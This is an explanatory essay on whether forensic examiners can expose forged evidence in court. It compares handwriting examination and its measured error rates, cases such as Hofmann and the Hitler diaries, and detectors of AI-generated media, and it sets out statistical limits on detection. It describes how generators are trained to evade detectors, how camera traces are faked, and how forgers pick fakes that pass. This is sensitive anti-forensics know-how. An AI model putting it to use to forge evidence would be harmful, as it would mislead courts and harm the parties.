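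In speech, training against one detector also greatly weakened another. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, report that after they tuned a voice generator against one detector, the equal error rate of a detector not used in the tuning rose from 0.85% to 21.1%. The equal error rate is measured at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. At that setting, a verdict of "genuine" had a likelihood ratio of about 117 before tuning and about 3.7 afterwards, which is weak support on ENFSI's scale. The 0.85% rate overstates how well a detector would do in real casework, because the detectors had been trained on untuned output from the same voice system, an advantage they would rarely have there.

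Keeping a test private therefore gives an examiner only partial protection. Secrecy helped somewhat in the speech experiment, where the targeted detector ended with an equal error rate of 39%, worse than the unseen detector's. But an expert whose unpublished test has a ratio of 117 against ordinary fakes could not quote that figure for a generator trained to pass someone else's test.

### Why the gains carry over

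Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that detectors built in different ways share weaknesses, so a generator that learns to exploit one detector may exploit others as well. They used three different detectors, one at a time, to steer an image generator towards pictures that the detector would classify as real. The three sets of pictures largely overlapped when mapped by the features one of the detectors uses. Three detectors are a small sample, and the overlap might be smaller for a test that measures something quite different, such as the geometry of a scene.

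Cao and colleagues used the overlap to improve the detectors. They added the hard fakes to the detectors' training data, labelled as fake, and retrained. Average balanced accuracy across the seven benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for one detector and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a stronger one. On five of the benchmarks, adding the hard fakes raised the weaker detector's average by 13.1 points, while adding extra pictures generated in the ordinary way from the same prompts raised it by only 4.6. Most of the benefit came from the first round, and a second and third round of steering and retraining added 1.3 and 0.7 points.

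The improvement was uneven. On images from FLUX, a relative of the model that Ye and colleagues tuned, the stronger detector rose from 49.3%, no better than guessing, to 66.8%. The weaker one stayed at chance on BigGAN even after retraining. The benchmark images came from generators that nobody had trained against these detectors, so the results don't show how long a retrained detector would keep working once someone used it as the next reward.

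## How forged handwriting differs

Courts still hear handwriting experts even though people forged handwriting long before AI generators existed, so perhaps expert comparison will survive generators too. Some forgers studied examiners' methods and prepared for the tests they knew about, so the usual reply that nobody trained a forger against the examiner is only partly true. But forgers worked slowly, by hand, and could not try out the examiner's test as often as they liked.

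### How a document examiner works

Suppose the woman suing her business partner also has a paper note that admits a debt to her and is signed with his name. A document examiner would compare the signature with exemplars he is known to have signed. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, explains that the exemplars must be the same type of writing as the disputed item and should date from roughly the same period, because handwriting changes over time. The examiner also needs several exemplars, since nobody signs exactly the same way every time.

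In *United States v. Starzecpyzel* (McKenna, 1995), Mary Wenderoth Kelly, vice-president of the board that certifies American examiners, told a federal court that her field rests on two principles: no two people write exactly alike, and no one person writes exactly the same way twice. Examiners call the differences within one person's writing natural variation. When the signature on the note differs from the exemplars, the examiner has to decide whether the difference falls within the partner's natural variation or points to another writer. Habits such as whether a loop runs clockwise or how a stroke ends are especially useful, because writers form them without thinking and an imitator may not notice them.

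*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The examiner first checks that each sample is original, naturally written and long enough to be useful, then compares the samples side by side and weighs the similarities against the differences. There is no generally accepted numerical model for this weighing. A second examiner verifies the conclusion.

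A forger has to reproduce the writer's pen movements as well as the letter shapes. Slow copying tends to leave shaky lines, odd pen lifts and retouched strokes, while a forger who writes quickly tends to slip back into their own habits. Tracing gives accurate shapes but often leaves the same shaky lines, and it can match the original more closely than natural variation would allow.

### How often examiners are wrong

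In the 1990s the FBI commissioned Moshe Kam, a computer scientist, to find out whether examiners have any special skill. *Proficiency of professional document examiners in writer identification* (Kam, Wetstein and Conn, 1994) reported that seven FBI examiners did significantly better than ten graduate students. *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (Kam, Fielding and Conn, 1997) reported that more than 100 professionals, given 144 pairs of documents each, wrongly matched 6.5% of the documents, while laypeople with a similar education wrongly matched 38.3%. All the documents were freely written, so nobody was trying to fool the examiners.

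Two later tests used imitations. Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues (2001), in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, had professionals and laypeople compare six genuine signatures with six unknown ones. Found and Rogers (2003), in *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program*, recruited two university staff members who had been forgers in earlier studies. Each received nine genuine signatures by one person and, over seven days, made 105 practice copies and 84 test copies. Twenty Australian and New Zealand examiners then judged all 168 test copies, mixed with genuine and disguised signatures. They recognised 95.6% of the copies as imitations and were undecided about nearly all the rest.

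Hicklin and colleagues ran the largest study of ordinary handwriting. They sent 86 practising examiners up to 100 comparisons each and deliberately paired different people whose writing looked alike, including ten pairs of twins. The study included no signatures, and as far as the researchers knew, no writer was disguising their own hand or imitating someone else's.

| Test | Another writer's work accepted | Genuine work rejected |
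|---|---|---|
| Kam and colleagues (2001), signatures, examiners | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| The same test, laypeople | 6.47% | 26.1% |
| Found and Rogers, signatures, examiners | 0.06% | 0% |
| Hicklin and colleagues, ordinary writing, examiners | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| The same study, twins only | 8.7% | – |

The 0.06% is less reliable than it looks. It represents two of 3,360 opinions, both from examiners who submitted a joint answer. All the forgeries were also copies of one person's signature, made by two people.

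Hicklin and colleagues' results give modest likelihood ratios. Examiners reached a definite verdict of "written by this person" in 54.0% of the comparisons where that was true and 3.1% of those where it was false, a ratio of about 17. If the other possible writer is a twin, the ratio falls by almost two-thirds, to about 6, because the twins' writing was more alike, even though they were not imitating each other.

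Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that the 3.1% is too low. He would leave out comparisons in which examiners reached no conclusion, which raises it to 3.6%, and also count wrong verdicts of "probably written", which brings it to roughly 9%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that examiners use "probably" to convey a weaker opinion, and that inconclusive answers do not count as correct either. A court can avoid the dispute by asking for a separate ratio for each verdict. Examiners answered "probably written" in 34.3% of same-writer comparisons and 4.8% of different-writer comparisons, a ratio of about 7.

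An examiner's confidence is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they had usually rated the comparison as easy or very easy. Eight of the 86 examiners made more than half of these errors.

Part of the experts' advantage comes from recognizing when a sample is inadequate and declining to answer, which is a useful skill but a different one from seeing what a layperson can't. Crot and Marquis (2024), in *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination*, put the average error rate across studies at 2.6% for experts and 20.2% for laypeople, but experts were also inconclusive 22% of the time, compared with 8% for laypeople. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes an experiment with disguised writing in which novices gave more correct answers than professionals (80% against 73%) but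 also made three times as many errors.

Examiners can also lose their advantage over novices when a signature gives them little to examine. Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024), in *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, tested 45 examiners and 101 novices on genuine and forged signatures. The examiners did better on signatures of medium and high complexity, but not on simple ones. Scurich and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to estimate error rates in casework.

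### Doubts in court

The defendants in *Starzecpyzel* were charged with conspiring to steal art from an elderly aunt, and a government expert was to testify that the aunt's signatures on two documents were forged. Judge McKenna found that handwriting examination could not count as scientific knowledge. One examiner, Kelly, could name no numerical standard for how far the slant of a letter had to differ before it indicated another writer. McKenna also noted that forgery makes the problem harder, because an imitator suppresses the differences between writers that the examiner relies on. He still admitted the testimony as a practical skill, comparing examiners to harbor pilots who learn a waterway by navigating it repeatedly, and planned to instruct the jury so that it would not mistake examiners for scientists.

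In 1999 the Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, scientific or not, which made it harder to admit testimony based on an untested skill. In *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting* (2016), Judge Jed Rakoff excluded all of a handwriting expert's testimony. The plaintiff claimed that somebody had forged her signature on a release. Her expert had compared it with supposedly genuine signatures from the plaintiff's lawyer, all undated or written after the dispute began. The expert conceded that she had only the lawyer's word that they were genuine. Rakoff thought the plaintiff might have disguised her handwriting in these samples. In one 2001 study he cited, examiners linked a person's disguised signature to their natural one only 30% of the time.

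The evidence on disguise is mixed. *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise* (Dyer, Found and Rogers, 2008) found that examiners could distinguish forgeries of one person's signature from that person's own disguised versions, but in the study by Scurich and colleagues, examiners detected only 11% of disguised signatures. The large study by Hicklin and colleagues, which came after *Almeciga*, supplies error rates that the field had lacked, but only for people writing naturally.

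### Four forgeries

Sylvia Howland, a wealthy Massachusetts woman, died in 1865. Her niece Hetty Robinson claimed the whole estate under an earlier will with an addendum that would have invalidated any later will. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, the executor's experts said that someone must have traced the signature on the addendum, because it was identical to the undisputed one on the will and Howland could not have reproduced it so exactly.

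In the case, which Robinson lost, the mathematician Benjamin Peirce estimated the odds of such a match. He compared 42 genuine signatures in pairs and found that about one downstroke in five coincided. In the disputed pair, all 30 downstrokes matched. If each match is independent, the chance of this is (1/5)³⁰, or about one in 10²¹. But the matches are unlikely to be independent, since two signatures written in similar conditions would probably agree on many strokes at once, so Peirce greatly overstated the odds against a match. His reasoning was still good, because an exact match was improbable for a genuine signature and expected for a traced one, and so counted against the document.

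A century later, experts accepted forgeries without the real writer's help. In the early 1970s the journalist Clifford Irving persuaded a publisher that the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes had authorised him to write Hughes's autobiography. His evidence included letters he had forged in Hughes's handwriting. The firm founded by Albert Osborn, who largely created the profession in America, examined them and concluded that it was "impossible" that anyone but Hughes had written them. The hoax collapsed only after Hughes denied the story in a telephone call with reporters and investigators traced the publisher's payments to Irving's wife. Irving then confessed.

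The Hitler diaries show how a handwriting comparison can fail when the reference samples are also forged. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired the diaries, after handwriting experts had matched sample pages to documents supposedly in Hitler's hand. Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also forged some of those documents, so the experts correctly found a shared writer but misidentified him as Hitler. West German government laboratories then exposed the diaries by examining their materials, including a paper whitener that manufacturers adopted only after the war. The low American standard for exemplars might not prevent this mistake.

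The forger Mark Hofmann came closest to training against the examiner. In the 1980s he sold forged documents, many about early Mormon history, to collectors and to the church. He studied how examiners authenticate old papers, made ink to period recipes, used old paper, and aged the ink artificially. Leading dealers accepted his work. In 1985, with his deals falling apart, he killed two people with bombs, and investigators re-examined the documents he had sold. Two examiners, George Throckmorton and William Flynn, saw under a microscope that the ink on many of them had cracked like reptile skin. They did not find this cracking on genuine documents of the same age, and Flynn reproduced it by making similar ink and ageing it artificially.

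Hofmann had prepared for the tests he knew about, but a new one caught him. His case is the best historical support for the hope that new forensic tests will keep exposing fakes. But the test was new to him only because nobody had described the cracking before, and finding it took a murder investigation. A document buyer or a judge in an ordinary contract dispute usually cannot commission that much work.

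### Forger and generator compared

A generator gets far more practice than any forger. Adversarial training can run for millions of cycles. Found and Rogers's volunteers made 27 copies a day, and at that rate one of them would need about a century to make a million. A determined forger might practise for years, so the difference is one of degree, but it is very large.

Forgers and AI generators get feedback that differs in speed and detail. When Osborn's firm accepted the Hughes letters, Irving learned that they had passed, but not which strokes had nearly given him away. Hofmann learned a little more with each sale. Like any forger, he could also inspect his own work, but he had to guess which flaws an examiner would notice. A discriminator immediately scores every generated item, and the training procedure can calculate how a small change to the generator would alter the score. A developer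 who uses a finished detector as a reward may get only a score for each item, but can get as many scores as the computing budget allows.

Forgers have long been able to read about what examiners look for, for example in Osborn's 1910 textbook. But a description is much less useful to a forger than the test itself, which handwriting examiners cannot hand over because much of it is their own trained judgment. If Kelly could not say how much slant was too much, a forger could not know what amount was safe.

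The vagueness that troubled McKenna and Rakoff therefore gave handwriting examination some protection. A detector with a fixed procedure and a measured error rate is easier to defend under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, but also easier for a developer to run thousands of times and train against. Examiners should not respond by making their methods vague, since a court cannot check a method that nobody can state. They could keep the exact tool private and let an independent body test it, although the speech experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that secrecy gives only partial protection.

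A forger can know that examiners look for hesitation and still hesitate, because his body limits what he can do. Hicklin and colleagues call handwriting a "learned neuromuscular activity", and years of practice have given the forger habits of his own. Generators have built-in weaknesses too, but a developer can sometimes remove one by changing a single step, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues did with the spectral trace. A forger cannot change his body this way, although he can use a machine to do the writing. This is closer to a difference of kind than of degree, and it weakens any argument that examiners will catch generators because they caught people.

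Paper documents carry physical traces that help an examiner. Kujau needed the right paper as well as the right handwriting, and Hofmann needed ink that had aged for 150 years. Skill at imitating handwriting could supply neither. A digital file contains only data, and software can write any of it, though some data are much harder to fake convincingly than others. The difference is between paper and files rather than between people and machines, since someone who forges a signature by hand and submits only a scan also avoids an ink test. The examiners in the study by Hicklin and colleagues worked entirely from scans.

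The clearest difference between a forger's skill and an AI generator is that the generator can be easily copied. A developer who trains one to pass a test can distribute it to thousands of people who have no skill themselves. Hofmann could not send anyone his ability as a file, and his output stopped when the police arrested him.

Because a generator's skill can be copied, an examiner has to reconsider how likely a good forgery is. If only a few people in the country could forge the partner's signature well enough to pass, the examiner could reasonably treat such a forgery as unlikely unless something connected one of them to the case. Once anyone can download the ability, the share of fakes that pass may rise across all cases at once. More practice and better feedback improve individual fakes, but good fakes become common because the skill can be copied, which a human forger's skill could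 not be.

### AI-generated handwriting

Generators can now produce handwriting, but the published results suggest that they do not yet imitate individual writers very well. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to protect handwriting samples against imitation by subtly altering the edges of the ink strokes. The researchers tested it by having two writer-recognition models pick the most likely author of each generated sample from a standard collection of handwriting. Without protection, the models ranked the imitated writer first for 11.9% of the samples and among the top five for 36.5%. With protection, the figures fell to 2.0% and 8.8%.

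An 11.9% rate is low for someone hoping to pass a comparison, but the models had to choose among many writers, while a document examiner usually has to decide whether one named person wrote the item. The models also measured only whose handwriting a sample resembled, not whether a person rather than a machine had written it. A generated signature could look human-written without resembling the target's handwriting, or the reverse.

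Some systems produce pen strokes rather than pictures of writing. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) uses a language model to plan handwriting as strokes stored as vector paths, and it can imitate a writer from limited samples. Its quality is lower for connected scripts such as Arabic. The paper warns that the system could be misused to forge signatures and recommends against using it where handwriting is used to authenticate someone.

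Examiners have published little on AI-forged handwriting. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) reports that traditional examination caught signatures forged by a GAN that researchers had built to work from a few examples. It caught them mostly because they had lower visual quality, which the researchers expect could improve. Developers would want to fix that flaw anyway.

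In June 2025 OSAC, a U.S. body that develops forensic standards, approved a research request titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*. It reports that no research had yet tested whether examiners can distinguish AI-generated handwriting from natural writing, and rates the need for such research as high. It also raises the question of whether the current standard, which requires examiners to determine if writing is original and look for signs of speed or distortion, obliges them to consider AI. The question is most pressing for copies, where there is no ink to inspect. The examiner Elaine Wooten, quoted in the request, expects that her colleagues' advantage over laypeople in spotting computer-generated writing "will wane".

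A machine can also put real ink on real paper. Signing machines such as the Autopen have long reproduced signatures for officials. If a machine repeats one stored signature, two copies may match too closely, the same weakness that exposed the Howland addendum. Newer writing robots can lift and lower the pen and vary the letters. If such a robot followed strokes planned by a generator, the writing would have wet ink and pen pressure without a forger's hesitation. The document could still be on the wrong paper, or in ink too new for its date.

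OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and ranks it as a medium priority. It reports that there is little research on whether examiners can recognise machine-penned writing. It cites one project, a 2019 study by a German document-examination institute. That study is now the basis of a workshop where examiners practise telling handwritten signatures from machine-written ones.

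## When no examination could tell the difference

New tests can keep exposing fakes, as one exposed Mark Hofmann's forgeries, only if some difference between genuine items and fakes remains to be found. Statisticians can measure how much the two differ, and the size of that difference limits how well any test, including one not yet invented, can tell them apart.

### The largest gap

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, define total variation distance (TV) as the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any one event. For genuine items and fakes:

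TV = max over events B of |P_real(B) − P_fake(B)|

An event can be anything an examiner might report, such as "the noise has property F" or "the detector's score is above 80". If 95% of genuine items and 1% of fakes have F, the gap for F is 0.94, so TV, the largest gap for any event, is at least 0.94. If training raises the share of fakes with F to 90%, the gap for F falls to 0.05, but TV can still be high if another property has a larger gap. TV is zero only if every property is equally common in both groups. This is the equilibrium of adversarial training.

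Suppose half of all items are fake and an examiner calls an item fake whenever B occurs. The examiner is then right with probability

½ P_fake(B) + ½ (1 − P_real(B)) = ½ + ½ (P_fake(B) − P_real(B)) ≤ ½ + TV/2.

P_fake(B) is also the share of fakes the examiner catches, and P_real(B) is the false-alarm rate, so

detections ≤ false alarms + TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake media is 0.1, no test can be more than 55% accurate when real and fake items are equally likely. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 11% of fakes. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a test based on the likelihood ratio of the whole item reaches the limit. But nobody can calculate that ratio exactly for real photographs, so actual tests do worse.

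At a TV of 0.1, some items can still be unambiguous. One fake in ten could have a glaring flaw that no genuine item has, while the other nine are perfect. But strong results become rare. A property 95 times as common among genuine items as among fakes, like F before training, could appear in at most about 10% of genuine items, so that property would not help about nine in ten honest proponents.

The 55% figure also assumes that genuine and fake media are equally likely. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that when the two distributions are identical, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. If 90% of disputed videos are genuine, a detector that calls every video genuine is 90% accurate but detects no fakes.

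To avoid fixing the odds or a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2,

which gives at most 0.595 when TV is 0.1. Their subject was text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. They also point out how demanding a good test is: to catch 90% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

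### More samples

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that this is too pessimistic because an investigator can often collect more than one sample. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If the human and AI sources differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of independent samples from each approaches 1 as the collections grow. In one of their text experiments, the detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two independent passages instead of one.

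Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, uses the rule that if two independent samples have TVs of a and b, the TV for the pair is at most 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For 20 independent samples with a TV of 0.1 each, the combined TV is therefore at most 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. This raises the limit on accuracy from 55% for one sample to 94% for all 20.

That is an upper limit, and the examiner may fall well short of it. The examiner can reach it if each fake has a 10% chance of showing a flaw that genuine items never have, because a set of 20 fakes then goes undetected only if none of them shows the flaw, which happens 12% of the time. If instead 55% of fakes and 45% of genuine items show the flaw, TV for one sample is still 0.1, but by another of Kontorovich's results, TV for 20 samples is at most 0.45, and accuracy at most 72%. Avital and colleagues note that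 in general nobody can work out the TV of a collection from the TVs of its members, even approximately. An examiner who knew only that TV was 0.1 could not say how many samples would be enough.

A court often has just one recording. The woman's 40-second video might contain 1,200 frames, but they are not independent samples, since each frame closely resembles the one before it and, if the video is fake, the same generator run would have produced them all. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples and shows that dependence raises the number of samples needed. At the extreme, if one fake video in ten has a flaw in every frame and the other nine have none, examining more frames doesn't help, and TV stays at 0.1.

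Dependence between frames can also help the examiner. The unstable teeth in the Putin deepfake, for instance, show up only when a viewer compares frames. The relevant figure is the TV for whole videos, which covers all the frames and the relations between them. It is at least as high as the TV for a single frame and may be much higher.

Experiments with still pictures by Aczel and colleagues suggest that larger generated items are easier to detect. The researchers trained diffusion models on medical scans at three sizes and trained discriminators to spot the output. Most discriminators did fairly poorly at 32 pixels square, but all were very accurate at 128. The generators were small and nobody had trained them to evade detection, so the result shows only that errors increase with size when a developer doesn't try to remove them.

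### A forger with a limited budget

TV describes fakes as they are, but a forger can alter them to pass an examination. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, analyse this as a game between an examiner and a forger. The examiner must decide whether an item came from a given source, such as a particular type of camera, while keeping false alarms very rare. The forger alters an item from a different source so that the examiner will accept it, but the average change per pixel is limited.

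The winner depends on the earth mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another of equal size. Here the piles represent how often each pixel value occurs in genuine items and in the forger's. If the forger's limit is at least as large as this distance, the examiner cannot reliably separate the two sources, however large the items are. If the limit is smaller, the examiner can bring both kinds of error toward zero as the items get larger.

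For example, suppose pixels are either black or white, and 60% are white in genuine items but only 50% in fakes. A forger can remove this difference by turning a tenth of all pixels from black to white. Flipping a tenth of the pixels at random would not remove it, because about half would still be white. So showing that a test withstands random noise does not show that it withstands a forger who changes the same number of pixels.

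In this game, the examiner's best strategy is to accept an item if its pixel values occur about as often as they do in genuine items. This holds whatever the forger does, so the examiner loses nothing by publishing the test. An earlier paper, *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013), presents game theory as a way out of the "cat and mouse loop" in which researchers keep attacking one another's latest method. It also covers the more realistic case in which both players know the genuine source only from examples, much as an examiner knows a phone from exemplars. This favours the forger, although the 2014 paper shows that the distance the forger must cover stays the same.

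In the model, the examiner can only count how often each pixel value occurs and can't consider where the pixels are. A real examiner could notice that the added white pixels are scattered across a black jacket. Tests of the frequency spectrum also depend on where the pixels are, so a forger who wins this game could still fail them.

On the other hand, the distortion limit may be too strict for generated video. It suits a forger who has to keep an existing picture recognisable. Someone who generates a video from scratch needs the man to appear to make the threat, but doesn't need to preserve any particular pixel. In practice, that forger is limited mainly by how well the generator has learned what genuine videos are like.

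### How close real generators come

*Uncertainty in Authorship (2025)* argues that detecting AI-generated text becomes impossible in the limit. Developers train language models to make human text as probable as possible, so with enough data and capacity the model's distribution should approach the human one, and TV should approach zero. Sadasivan and colleagues found some evidence of this trend in two experiments, one with an artificial dataset of three-token sequences and one with four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Larger models had a lower TV in both. But estimating TV for realistic text is so hard that for GPT-2 they first had to sort the vocabulary into five groups. A court can't infer from either result how close TV is to zero for today's video generators.

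There are reasons to expect a high TV for image files straight from the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that under common conditions a perfect discriminator exists even when the generated pictures look very good. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives an example of a generator that turned 512 random numbers into pictures described by about 3 million numbers. Its possible outputs are like a thin sheet in a large room, with genuine photographs scattered throughout. Every point on the sheet may be close to some photograph, but hardly any photograph lies exactly on it, so checking whether a picture is on the sheet separates the two almost perfectly. When Arjovsky and Bottou stopped training a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, the discriminator sometimes reached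 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

Those generators were GANs, but many diffusion models leave a comparable trace through their decoder, the component that expands the compressed picture into pixels. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) tested for this trace by compressing and decoding pictures. A generated picture barely changes because it has already been through the decoder, while a photograph changes more. Using the generator's exact decoder, Pandey caught 94–100% of generated images from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false-alarm rate, so TV between those images and the comparison photographs was at least 0.89.

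When Pandey used a nearly identical version of the decoder, the share caught fell to between 7% and 42%. TV did not change, because the images were the same. Although a low TV rules out every good test, a high TV guarantees only that one exists, and an examiner may not have it. If the woman used a private generator, an examiner might not have the one component that would expose it.

This also affects whether examiners should keep their tests secret. Secrecy doesn't help if TV is near zero, because there is nothing to find, or in Barni and Tondi's game, because the examiner already has the best test. Real examiners seem to be in neither position, because differences remain but each test detects only some of them. A forger who doesn't know which test will be used has to remove more differences, which fits the partial protection secrecy gave in the speech experiment by Cui and colleagues.

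### The examiner moves last

The best argument for optimism is that a fake stops changing once someone files it, while forensic tests keep improving. If the woman files her video in 2027 and the trial is in 2029, the examiner can use tests invented in those two years, which the developers could not have trained the generator against.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked whether it matters that one of two pictures is a fake if nobody can tell them apart by looking. As Allesøe recounts in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, Goodman answered that it already matters, because people can train themselves to see more. Failing to see a difference today does not prove that nobody will see one later, and knowing that one picture is a fake gives the viewer a reason to look for a difference.

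Goodman's main example was the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Van Meegeren Forgery Case*, he painted six false Vermeers between 1937 and 1943 and developed ways of ageing the paint to pass chemical tests. One of the paintings reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war the Dutch authorities charged van Meegeren with selling a national treasure to the enemy, so he confessed to forgery and painted another "Vermeer" under supervision to prove it. Goodman observed that experts who had accepted one false Vermeer then used it as a standard for judging the next. Once they had moved the fakes into a separate group, the differences from real Vermeers looked so obvious that even informed amateurs wondered how anyone had been fooled.

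The van Meegeren case supports examiners less than it first appears to, because his confession exposed him, and experts learned to see the differences after he told them which pictures were his. A court cannot count on a confession. Examiners of AI media have one advantage over art historians because they can make as many known fakes as they like with any generator they can obtain.

Moving last also helps less if the file no longer contains the evidence. Under the data processing inequality, which Kontorovich cites, processing genuine items and fakes in the same way cannot increase the TV between them. Compression usually lowers it. In Pandey's experiments, the trained detectors scored 19 to 27 percentage points lower on pictures that had been resized and saved again as JPEGs, or slightly blurred. If the woman says she has only the copy that a messaging app sent her, a better test in 2029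 can use only the differences that survived the app. She may be telling the truth, since people often lose originals.

A forger can also make many videos and file the best one. If a test catches 94% of a generator's output, a forger who can run that test would need about 17 attempts, on average, to get a video that passes. The court will see the video the forger chose, so the relevant TV is between genuine items and filed fakes, which may be much lower than the TV between genuine items and everything the generator produces. Choosing videos that pass today's tests gives the forger less protection against a test that doesn't exist yet, but it still helps if the new test detects the same flaws.

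Finally, a new test is of little use to the man until a judge will admit it. To satisfy Rule 702, he would probably need an expert who had tried it on genuine and fake videos like the disputed one, including compressed copies, and measured its error rate. Publishing those results lets other developers start training generators against the test, though it can't help whoever made the fake already in court.

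The case may also end before anyone develops a test that can expose the video. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60 gives a losing party at most a year after judgment to seek relief because of newly discovered evidence or an opponent's fraud. If the jury believes the video in 2029 and the test is ready in 2031, the man is too late unless he qualifies for a narrow exception, such as fraud on the court.

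## Which properties remain hard to reproduce

A test invented in 2029 will expose the phone video only if it measures something the forger could not reproduce in 2027. Properties differ in what a forger needs to reproduce them. For some, a large collection of genuine recordings is enough, because a generator can learn any regularity the recordings share. Correct shadows also require a correct model of how light behaves. To reproduce a particular phone's noise pattern, the forger needs the phone or pictures taken with it. Other properties must match records the forger doesn't control, such as a log of the power grid's frequency or the bill for repairing a wall.

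Which of these properties are hardest to reproduce depends on who the forger is. The woman in the lawsuit can't change the grid operator's log, but she owns the phone and works in the office where she says she filmed.

### Compression history and file structure

JPEG compression makes a photograph's file smaller by dividing the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Saving the picture again with a different step can leave gaps in these values. Suppose a phone rounds to multiples of 5 and an editing program later rounds to multiples of 3. A strength of 5 becomes 6, 10 becomes 9 and 15 stays 15, but nothing becomes 3, 12 or 18. An examiner who finds those gaps has good evidence that the file did not come straight from the phone.

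Cameras leave another trace because each point on the sensor usually measures only one colour, and software fills in the other two from neighbouring points. Camera models do this differently, so a picture assembled from two cameras may contain inconsistent patterns, as Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Don't Guess, Escalate*.

A forger can reproduce some traces, such as those a camera model leaves, from examples alone. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019) trained a network on sample photographs to add a camera model's traces to synthetic images, and the images fooled detectors the network had not trained against. Often a forger doesn't need to train anything, because a fake video sent through a messaging app comes out with much the same compression and file structure as a genuine one. The app also damages any earlier traces.

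A file structure that doesn't match the claimed phone is more informative, but only if the examiner knows how much genuine files vary. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) sorted pictures from four recent phone models by resolution, lens, software version and the set of labels the phone writes into the file. This produced 125 combinations, 102 of which were each found in only one user's pictures. An examiner with only two or three genuine files for comparison could easily mistake an uncommon setting for tampering.

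### The generator's own decoder

Pandey's test looks for pictures that barely change when they are compressed and decoded again. It depends on having the generator's exact decoder, which can be hard to identify. Pandey predicted that the published decoder of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, would detect SDXL's pictures, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it detected 7% of them. The developers had released two slightly different versions of the decoder, and the other version detected all the pictures. A positive result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.4 with the first version and 20 with the other. None of the eight decoders Pandey tried detected more than 8.5% of the pictures from Adobe's Firefly when the comparison photographs were shrunk to the same size. On a collection of images from the web, the best decoder detected 37%.

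Forgers may also be able to remove such traces deliberately. Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked 14 methods of tracing images to their generators and often succeeded more than 80% of the time.

A positive result also shows only that a picture went through a decoder, which happens to a real photograph too when someone edits it with a tool built on that decoder. One of Pandey's detectors flagged 98% of real photographs that had been through the process once with no deliberate changes. Such a finding would contradict a claim that the file is straight from the camera, but would not show that the scene is invented.

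### The camera fingerprint

No two image sensors are exactly alike. Because of tiny manufacturing flaws, each pixel reads slightly too high or too low, always by about the same proportion:

recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + k) + other noise

A pixel with k = 0.01 records a brightness of 200 as about 202 in every picture. The values of k for all the pixels make up the camera fingerprint, which specialists call photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. To test whether a phone took a disputed picture, an examiner does the following:

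1. Take several pictures with the phone, preferably of something plain and bright, such as a clear sky.
2. Smooth each picture with software and subtract the smoothed version, which leaves mostly noise.
3. Combine the noise from all the pictures, giving more weight to bright areas. Random noise tends to cancel, and the fixed pattern remains. In symbols, the estimate for each pixel is Σ(noise × brightness) ÷ Σ(brightness²).
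4. Extract the noise from the disputed picture in the same way.
5. Multiply the fingerprint by the disputed picture's brightness, and calculate how well the result correlates with that picture's noise at every possible alignment.
6. Divide the square of the highest correlation by the average squared correlation at other alignments. This gives the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE.

Examiners usually treat a PCE above 60 as a match. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) traces that threshold to a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. The test detected the right camera 97.6% of the time and had a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio of a match was about 98,000.

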